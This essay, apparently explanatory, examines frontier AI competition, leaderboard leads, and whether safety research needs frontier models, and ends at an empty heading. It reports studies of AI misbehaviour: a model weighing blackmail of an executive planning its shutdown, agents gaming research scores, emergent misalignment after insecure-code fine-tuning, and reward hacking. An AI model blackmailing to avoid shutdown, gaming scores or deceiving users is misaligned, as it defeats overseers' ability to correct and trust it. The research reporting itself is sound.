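# Competition between frontier AI developers and the case for building a frontier model

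## The frontier, the companies at it and how close together they are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. A handful of companies build such models, and they compete for the same customers, researchers and computer chips. Some also say they have to build frontier models to make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), traces the company's founding to that idea. He argues that Anthropic could leave the world with less risk from AI than if the company did not exist, by building carefully, publishing its safety techniques and giving rivals reasons to match it. He acknowledges that a company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

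Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how many companies are near the frontier and how long they stay there. A model counts as frontier-competitive if it is close enough to the best one that customers, researchers and governments treat it as an alternative. A developer's lead is the time a rival would need, at the current pace of progress, to match the developer's best model. Published rankings use points, so much of the disagreement about who is ahead, and by how much, starts with how to convert points into weeks or months.

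### How a model is made

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, get much of their skill from reinforcement learning. The developer then tests the model's abilities and dangers, adds safeguards, and either releases it or keeps it for internal use.

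A lead can arise at any of these points. One developer may train a larger model than its rivals. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models from many developers, took the model's accuracy on factual questions as a hint that it was larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. Better engineering can also produce a lead. *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, relays the company's statement that faster training infrastructure let it run more rounds of reinforcement learning. GLM-5 also uses a method from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, that cuts the computation needed for long texts, so rivals may soon adopt an engineering advance of this kind.

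Reinforcement learning looks like the main recent source of faster progress across the field, though the evidence is only a coincidence in timing. The research institute Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that frontier progress became about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. The dates match only loosely, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September.

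### Who is at the frontier

In November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The index combines nine evaluations, including tests of office work, programming, physics and factual knowledge, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives each a fixed weight. In mid-November Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second. OpenAI took second place with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The next day Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis scored slightly above Carbon.

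Ten weeks earlier, on 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the developers in quite a different order: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models), Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that industry insiders were asking whether Google could still catch up. Its best model ranked tenth, and a flagship promised for June had not appeared. Google already had its chips and researchers in September, when it ranked seventh among developers. A company's rank on a given day depends heavily on where it is in its release cycle, so a low rank is weak evidence that the company has dropped out.

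Behind the leaders is a larger group that mostly releases open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download and run. Most of its strongest members are Chinese. The table compares open-weight models with GPT-6 Astra, the closed model that OpenAI released in September and had replaced by mid-November. The open-weight figures come from Artificial Analysis' mid-November comparison, *开放权重模型比较*, and the GPT-6 Astra figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. "Effort" is the amount of reasoning the user asks the model to do.

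| Model | Developer | Country | Index score | Blended price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | OpenAI | United States | 57 | $7.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, lowest effort | OpenAI | United States | 43 | $7.70 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | 46 | $1.54 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 33 | $0.18 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 32 | $0.90 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 31 | $0.18 |
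| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 30 | $0.18 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 26 | $0.40 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the only open-weight model here that can fairly be called competitive with the frontier. It scores 11 points below GPT-6 Astra at full effort and 3 points above GPT-6 Astra at its lowest setting, so the two are already substitutes for a customer who wants cheap, quick answers. The other open-weight models trail by 24 points or more. Tencent's Hy4, a strong Chinese model, is missing from the list. It comes second to Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 327 against 341, in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, which uses a different scale.

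### How often the lead changes

The Intelligence Index is a poor guide to history, because its makers keep replacing the tests. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the edition of June 2026, and that number does not compare with the 57 in the table. For longer stretches Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks so that models remain comparable after any single test has become too easy. The method is to fit, for each benchmark, a logistic curve:

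expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's steepness, or how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch estimates all three from the observed scores, then sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025), so the zero point is arbitrary.

On this index, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, reporting work by the Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee, counted 17 changes of leader from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest after GPT-4's was that of OpenAI's o1, at just over three months.

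These figures track models rather than companies. In eight of the 17 changes of lead in Epoch AI's published table of scores, a company replaced its own model, as when GPT-5.4 Pro replaced GPT-5.3 Codex. The other nine moved the lead from one company to another. Counted by company, the median stay in first place was about eleven weeks, but the stays varied widely in length. OpenAI led for 668 of the 831 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, or about 80% of the time, while Google's two stays lasted 16 and 23 days. A later count by Globaia, a website that redraws Epoch's data, shows the lead passing between companies 12 times since GPT-4.

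Even some of the nine changes between companies may not be real. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8, but Epoch's 90% confidence interval on each of these scores is at least about six points wide. In such cases the index shows little more than that the two models were roughly level.

It also covers only models that outsiders can test. OpenAI's last long lead, from December 2025 to June 2026, overlaps with months when Anthropic had a strong model, Mythos, that it chose not to release generally. The critical technology blog Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate, posted in October, that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting from February to June. Amodei is not a neutral judge of his company's lead, and outsiders have no public score from February to check his estimate against. But unreleased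 models certainly exist. TheZvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November release, points out that the evaluation organisation METR had already studied a newer internal model at the company.

### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China use the same index. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 and an average gap of 8 points.

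Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Epoch scores it at 157.3. The first model to exceed that score was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was 19 weeks behind, near the short end of the Chinese range. The American companies outside the top three were no closer that month. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scored about 154, a level that OpenAI had passed in December 2025. The gap between the leaders and the rest is therefore not simply a gap between American and Chinese companies.

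When two models have no such history to look up, the usual method is to divide the gap in points by the pace of the frontier. Epoch gives the pace as 14 points a year since September 2024, and in Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* as about 15 since April 2024. Taking the middle, a model that leads by two points is ahead by

2 ÷ 14.5 = 0.14 years, or about seven weeks.

A model's median stay at the top is also seven weeks, so a company can expect to lose a lead of about two points before its next release.

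The calculation is rough, mainly because the scores are uncertain. The interval for Claude Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which at this pace equals 23 weeks, more than three times the lead in the example. The lead also depends on which model Fable 5 is compared with. It was less than three weeks ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's most powerful version at the time, and nearly 14 weeks ahead of the ordinary GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis used the ordinary GPT-5.5 for its comparison in June, when it put Anthropic "nearly 5 points ahead of any other lab's best model" on its own index.

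The pace of progress has also changed. Before April 2024 it was about 8 points a year, so a two-point lead would have meant 13 weeks. Progress also comes in jumps, one release at a time, while dividing a gap in points by the annual pace assumes steady progress. This can make a large difference. In Epoch's open-weight figures, an 8-point gap at 14.5 points a year comes to more than six months, but Epoch puts the average lag at four. A claim that a company leads by "two months" is best read as anything from no lead to half a year.

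### What a place at the frontier earns and costs

Developers charge more for better models. Anthropic priced Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its previous best model. OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6 Astra, two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the table above, Astra's blended price is five times Kimi K3.1 Pro's and more than forty times DeepSeek's. These prices show that some customers will pay several times as much for the most capable models, though higher prices don't necessarily mean higher profits, since larger models also cost more to run.

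Anthropic has told investors that its income depends partly on its position among frontier developers. It filed a share prospectus on 26 October 2026, ahead of an $81 billion offering. In the risk section, quoted by Tech Trenches, the company warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. Risk sections list whatever might go wrong, and Anthropic did not estimate the loss. Still, a company has legal reasons not to misstate its risks, and Anthropic's public case for building frontier models has to overcome this link between safety work, slower progress and lost sales.

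The best model may also help its owner build the next one. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and reported, in Tech Trenches' summary, that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. If that is right, a frontier company can use its newest model to speed up development before competitors can buy access to it. However, METR called the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR had found most informative.

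Some economists doubt that being at the frontier will stay profitable. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, Brad DeLong cites a calculation that the top model's lead over the pack has shrunk from 26% to 6% on Epoch's index. He argues from this that models are becoming a commodity and that the money will go to firms that build useful systems on top of them. The percentages are weak evidence because Epoch's scale has an arbitrary zero. 6% of a score of 150 is 9 points, which is more than seven months of progress at the recent pace. DeLong's point about prices has better support. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in September at about 40% of the cost per task. A company can charge extra for being ahead only while it is ahead, which tends to be a matter of weeks.

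Against these earnings stands the cost of the computing power. OpenAI does not disclose the size of its models, so the bill for first place is not public, but an open-weight model allows a rough estimate of the price of coming close. Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. Supposing that Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed round number, the total is

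6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need about eight weeks for that. This is a minimum, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, failed runs, smaller experiments and the chips that serve customers afterwards. Globaia puts the growth of computing power in AI at fivefold a year. At that rate, a company that kept its computing power fixed would have only a fifth of what it needed to keep its position a year later.

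## Whether safety research needs a frontier model

A developer must keep buying more computing power to stay at the frontier, so a company founded for the sake of safety needs a reason to compete. Anthropic gives the best-known reason in its essay *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argues that some dangers, and some methods of dealing with them, appear only in the most capable models. Researchers therefore need such models to study them, and Anthropic concludes that it should build its own.

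### The argument, premise by premise

Anthropic begins with a view of how science works. Researchers make quick progress when they can test ideas against the thing they are studying, and without such tests they may spend years on problems that never arise. This alone would not require a large model, as Anthropic acknowledges. Its case for large models rests on four further claims:

1. Some of the worst dangers may arise only in models near human level. A model has to be quite capable before it can deceive its developers, for example.
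2. Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model judges and corrects its own answers against a written list of principles, and debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
3. Safety methods may work differently as models grow, and researchers have to measure the change if they want to protect future models.
4. If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models can give convincing evidence of it.

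If all four are true, they show that somebody should do safety research on large models, but OpenAI or Google could in principle allow that research on theirs. Anthropic gives part of its reason for building its own models in a footnote, where it argues that work on interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning takes more than the ability to send a model questions, so it has to develop models internally. It also wants an organisation that puts safety first and has practice in building new safety research into real products.

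Anthropic accepts that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It describes its strategy as a balancing act but says much less about why it would maintain that balance. The independent researcher Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, objects that founders, funders and employees face strong incentives to accelerate, and that Anthropic doesn't explain why other developers would pay attention to its safety work.

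Anthropic also recognized that some safety research should not use a frontier model. It planned to deliberately train deception and similar traits into small models, because they could do little harm with them, and ruled out doing so with models capable of serious damage.

### Four kinds of access

Whether outsiders can do the rest depends on what they need to do with a model. The simplest kind of access lets them ask it questions through a chat window or an API (an interface that lets software send requests). This is enough to measure behaviour, such as whether a model flatters users, lies under pressure, or gives way to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safeguards). It also lets a researcher use the model as an assistant. Anyone who pays can have this access, but usually only from the day of release. Users also reach the model through the developer's filters, so an outsider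 can't always tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers use it to produce a bad trait deliberately and study how it arises, or to see how easily further training can undo a model's safety training. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private copy on its own computers, and the customer can then question the copy without holding its parameters. The developer decides which models, training methods and data it will accept. Researchers can fine-tune an open-weight model themselves without asking anyone's permission.

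Reading a model's internal activations requires access to its parameters. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes while it processes a text, and reading or altering them is the basis of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer how a network reaches its outputs. Makers of closed models generally don't release the parameters, so outsiders mostly work on open-weight models. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, considered academia well suited to this field because improving interpretability techniques doesn't require the largest models. Open-weight models now trail the best by only about four months, but running the strongest of them takes a lot of hardware. At one byte each, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 2.8 terabytes, the full memory of twenty Nvidia H200 chips, and processing text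 requires additional memory.

The last kind of access is control over training. A researcher who has it can change one ingredient and train again, or compare checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Such experiments can show which step in a model's production gave it a trait. At frontier scale, developers reserve this control for their staff and a few partners, although an embedded evaluator may see much of the training process. Outsiders can do the same work on a small scale. For instance, the Allen Institute for AI published the training data and intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo 3 models along with the final parameters.

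Anthropic's footnote was close to the truth in March 2023, when outsiders could do little with the best models except prompt them. It's now too strong on fine-tuning. It's also too strong on interpretability for researchers who are satisfied with an open-weight model. It still holds for access to the activations of closed models and for training at the frontier.

### Automated safety researchers

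In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that appears at first to support its argument. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do alignment research, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), jailbreaks and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each failure, they picked a small open-weight model (roughly two to seven billion parameters) for the agents to repair.

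Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score, which the other four agents could see. It then tried again. Other copies of Opus 4.8 checked the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

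share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years in the field, each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that started without one.

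The headline figures understate how well the humans did. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The humans also had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates it. Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison.

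How much of this needed a frontier developer? The agents ran on a very capable model, but the experiment used it only by sending it requests. The models under repair were open-weight, and Anthropic has released the software. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for the full 48 hours on one failure cost

5 × 48 × $4 = $960,

plus the rent of a few chips. All ten failures come to about $9,600, which is within reach of a university group. Somebody had to build Opus 4.8 first, but the researchers who benefit from it don't have to be the people who built it.

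Outsiders could not have run a smaller experiment in the same work, because it used an unfinished model and companies don't sell those. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a checkpoint of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training, and asked it to fix all ten failures at once. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The experiment is close to the case that matters most for the future, in which a weaker model has to align a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the checkpoint scored 158, a difference of about seven weeks of progress and well within the uncertainty of the scores, so the experiment is weak evidence about aligning a much more capable successor.

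All these tasks had benchmarks that showed the agents whether a repair had worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that important parts of alignment research have no such check. Automated researchers could make systematic errors there that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving a developer confident in an unsafe model. Even where benchmarks existed, Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

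### Reading what a model does not write

Anthropic's main interpretability paper of July 2026 makes a better case for inside access. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model has in play but doesn't mention. As a model processes a text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, or vector, for every token. The researchers calculated how a small change in that vector would alter the model's later output, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. The average is a matrix, J, which converts a hidden vector, h, into words:

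lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each word, "norm" rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words the model is disposed to use, whether or not it does.

They applied this lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where the model, acting as an email assistant, learns that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", and also "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues then deleted the parts of the vectors that corresponded to "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and similar words. The share of runs in which the model stated that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model still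 refused in the other 167, often on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not come only from recognising the test. Someone who could only question the model, and not edit its vectors, would have seen no blackmail attempts.

This result required the activations of a closed model that was capable enough to notice a test. A model noticing a test is the kind of hazard that Anthropic's first premise describes. The result did not require the newest model, since Sonnet 4.5 was nine months old when the paper appeared and Anthropic had released several stronger models by then.

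The method spread quickly to people without access to Claude. Anthropic published the code under an open licence, and *jspace lenses* used it to fit lenses for five open-weight models. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, includes one from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He reports reproducing the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model small enough for a single large chip. In his experience, ten short prompts are enough to fit a lens. He expects the method to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, with many false positives. Outsiders can therefore check whether the method works, but they have to rely on Anthropic's account of the blackmail result.

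### A discovery made from outside

The best counterexample to the argument is the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, a group working mostly outside the large developers. They used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked the model a selected set of eight questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

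In the control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a security class. So the cause was apparently the assistant's implied intention to harm the user, rather than the faulty code itself. The group also found the effect in open-weight models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

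The group discovered this worrying fact about how training generalises using free models and a service open to paying customers. GPT-4o was nine months old, and OpenAI's o1 had already overtaken it. The finding is still consistent with Anthropic's premises. The effect was stronger in GPT-4o than in the smaller GPT-4o mini, which fits the claim that some problems grow with capability. The group could also study GPT-4o only because OpenAI had built it and chose to sell fine-tuning.

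It also left open whether a developer could produce the same thing by accident. To test this, MacDiarmid and colleagues first trained a model on documents that describe ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from a production process. The model learned to cheat, and it became misaligned in ways that nobody had trained into it. Further safety training fixed its behaviour in chat but not in longer programming work. An outside group can show that a narrow flaw in the data may make a whole model misaligned, but only someone with a developer's training environments can find out whether this can happen in the developer's own process.

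### Staying slightly behind

In its essay, Anthropic warns against leaving the most careful researchers with models "far behind the frontier". Critics reply that the company could stay slightly behind by letting a rival release a better model first and following a few months later with something similar. Its researchers would still have full access to a model close to the best, and its releases would not set a new standard for rivals to beat.

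Anthropic once did something similar. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research rather than releasing it, and began deploying it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A developer can likewise keep a strong model in-house for its researchers while its products trail the market, provided it can pay for the model some other way.

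Researchers who use a model three months behind the frontier give up little general capability. The frontier advances 14.5 points a year on Epoch's index, so a three-month lag amounts to 3.6 points, less than the width of the uncertainty interval on a single model's score. People who argue for building frontier models have two replies.

One argument is that new hazards show up first in the most capable models. An average over many benchmarks can hide a sudden gain in one dangerous skill, and a company three months behind the leader would first see that skill after the leader's customers had had access to it for three months. This is plausible, but a company can have the model and still miss the hazard. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as that seen in the incidents. It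 has since added tests for the behaviour.

The other reply is about money. Revenue from the best model pays for the computing power that the next one needs. A follower needs less computing power, however. If computing power at the frontier grows fivefold a year, a company that stays three months behind needs, at any moment,

5^(−0.25) ≈ 0.67

of what the leader has. It can hold that position as long as its budget for computing power falls by no more than a third. Whether the budget would fall further is the real disagreement, and no company has published an estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro's low price suggests a steep loss, but any hosting company can offer an open-weight model and so push its price down. A closed model a few months behind would probably keep more of its price. Google could afford to rank seventh in September because it has other businesses to pay for its models. Anthropic has nothing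 comparable, so the risk of falling behind and staying there is greater for it.

Little of that money is for the safety experiments described here. Repairing a small model cost about a thousand dollars in agents' time, and fitting a lens takes a few short texts. The large expense is the frontier model itself, so the argument from revenue holds only to the extent that the research requires one.

Much safety research does not need a frontier model. Work on interpretability methods, on how bad traits spread through a model and on repairs for known failures loses little when done on models a few months behind the frontier. The Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o results both came from models that were nine months old. The same is mostly true of studies of how a safety method changes with scale, since they need a series of models more than the latest one, though they can miss an abrupt change at the frontier.

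Some safety work has to be done while a model is new. Developers need to test a new model and add safeguards before release, and experiments on an unfinished checkpoint are useful mainly while the developer can still change the training. It is less clear whether automated safety research needs a frontier model. If developers use their newest models to speed up capability work, a safety team with older models may fall behind, even if those models do good research.

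The urgent work also applies least to other developers' models. When Anthropic tests and repairs a new Claude model, it makes that model safer but learns little about the model OpenAI will release the following month. Being at the frontier lets a company do this work on its own models, but other developers have to do the same to make theirs safer.

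## How a leading developer can change safety practice at other companies

A company that wants to reduce the risk from other developers' models has to change what those developers do. Amodei calls his way of doing this the race to the top. One developer shows that a good safety practice is possible by adopting it, and competition for staff, customers and public approval pushes the others to match it. He compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and distinguishes it from hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because it expects the others to do so, but he thinks the race to the top can counteract this.

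### How a practice spreads

Amodei describes four ways a developer can influence safety practice at other companies, and publication is the simplest. The developer describes a safety technique, and other companies adopt it as they would any other engineering advance. Rivals will readily adopt a technique that also makes their products better or cheaper, but they have much less reason to adopt one that delays a release or makes a model less capable.

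Recruitment is the channel Amodei describes in most detail. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, he writes, and many joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice. Whenever one of them accepts, he says, "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". After hearing this from a few candidates, he says, the other companies nearly always start to take X more seriously. They might do so because few people can do this work, and a company that keeps losing candidates for the same reason may find it cheaper to adopt the practice than to keep raising its offers.

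The evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he doesn't name the practice involved in any particular case. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the essay in his newsletter thezvi, argues that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, whether or not those practices decided their choice. If they repeat the praise elsewhere, other companies may overestimate how much a practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good. But a company probably won't keep up an expensive practice for long on the strength of exaggerated praise, since it can see whether its hiring improves after it adopts the practice.

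Amodei makes a weaker claim about customers, saying they "sometimes" have a similar effect. A business that lets an AI agent work on its files wants the agent to stay within its instructions, and it can demand the same tests from every supplier. It cares less about whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, because the harm would fall mostly on other people. Customers can also press developers to loosen restrictions. Dubach (2026) recounts in *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's mission and finances, that the US Department of Defense tried to renegotiate Anthropic's bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but by then rivals had seen that a restriction can lose a developer a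 very large customer.

Public risk analyses influence other companies more indirectly. When one developer publishes a detailed account of what its models might do, legislators, journalists and outside researchers learn what such an account can contain and can ask other developers why theirs is less detailed. Amodei expects this to improve public oversight of the whole industry. Mowshowitz values the risk reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and occasionally Google have published, which he often finds alarming or embarrassing to the companies. But he doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that an unwilling developer couldn't game.

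### What leading adds to a company's influence

Amodei's view that a company influences its rivals more when it leads is plausible for all four channels. More researchers want to work for the leader, more customers compare it with their current supplier, and rivals can't dismiss its precautions as the reason it fell behind. But to keep this influence, the company has to continue producing the best model, which speeds up the field. Amodei says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension but that its record supports the strategy. He also says the company has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

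Amodei writes in a footnote to the essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front, but less powerfully. This weakens the case for leading, because a company can count as a benefit of leading only the influence over rivals that it would not have in second or third place.

Suppose that a practice would cut the risk from a rival's models by 10%. Suppose also that the rival has a 40% chance of adopting the practice if the company that introduced it is a close second, and a 60% chance if that company leads. Leading then reduces the expected risk from the rival's models by

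(0.60 − 0.40) × 10% = 2%.

If leading accelerates development enough to add more than 2% to that risk, the company would do better to stay second. The figures are invented, and a company that spreads several practices would gain more. But the calculation shows that a company can have a large influence on its rivals and still have a weak argument for being first.

Dubach questions whether leading gives a developer more influence over other companies' safety practices. He argues that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic's practices as it becomes a credible competitor for revenue and contracts. That seems right if Anthropic wins those contracts because its models are more capable, since rivals would then invest in capability. But if it wins them because customers trust its safeguards, rivals have more incentive to copy those safeguards.

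### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes it as the first safety framework of its kind, and says that other leading companies followed suit. Under such a framework, a developer tests whether its models have dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to replicate themselves outside the developer's control. The developer commits to stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, and promises to hold back a model until those safeguards are in place. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

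The three policies have a similar structure, but Dubach points out that this does not prove copying, because the companies faced similar regulatory pressure. The obvious candidate for a common cause is the AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised on 21 May 2024 to publish frameworks of this type before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

OpenAI published its framework five months before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot have caused it. Google DeepMind published four days before the summit, when it would have known what was coming, so its framework could be a response to Anthropic, the summit or both. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline. This suggests that the summit prompted them, because companies copying Anthropic on their own initiative would be unlikely to all pick the same month.

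Even OpenAI may have had other reasons. Before an earlier summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including their plans for what it called responsible capability scaling. The idea also came from outside Anthropic, which credited ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, with the framework that inspired its own. ARC Evals was promoting the idea to the whole industry.

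Still, governments can more easily ask for a policy that one company has already adopted. The Seoul commitments asked each company to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. Anthropic had done much the same eight months earlier, so some of the government pressure that looks like an independent cause may be Anthropic's indirect influence. ARC Evals probably supplied the idea, Anthropic showed that a developer would accept it, and the summits brought in companies that would not have acted alone. Frameworks published from 2026 onwards add little to this evidence, because California's SB 53 now requires large developers to have one.

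Anthropic published its policy in the middle of the year when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model, so if OpenAI copied Anthropic, it was copying a company with a weaker model.

### Constitutional AI

Google's use of Constitutional AI is a clearer case of copying. Anthropic published the method in December 2022. A year later, in its technical report on the first Gemini models, Google wrote that it had produced some of its safety training data with a method loosely inspired by Anthropic's. Google used versions of its own content policy as the "constitution" and had a language model revise answers and choose between candidates. It reported that its overall approach dealt with most of the harms it had identified in text answers, without making the model noticeably less helpful.

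Regulation is a poor explanation here, since no law told developers to train their models this way, and Google named its source. Developers also had an obvious commercial reason to use the method, because it made safety training cheaper by having a model do work that human raters would otherwise have done. So the case is good evidence that useful techniques spread through publication, but weak evidence about safety practices that require a developer to give up a lot of time, money or capability.

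It is also a second case of a developer influencing other companies without leading the field. In December 2022 Anthropic had not yet released a model to the public. It didn't need the best product on the market, but it did have its own large language model on which to show that the method worked, which fits its argument that safety researchers need capable models.

Google DeepMind reproduced Anthropic's interpretability lens much sooner after publication, but on an open-weight model. A successful reproduction shows that a rival's researchers are interested in the work, while Google's report on Gemini describes a method the company used to train a product.

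### Embedded evaluators

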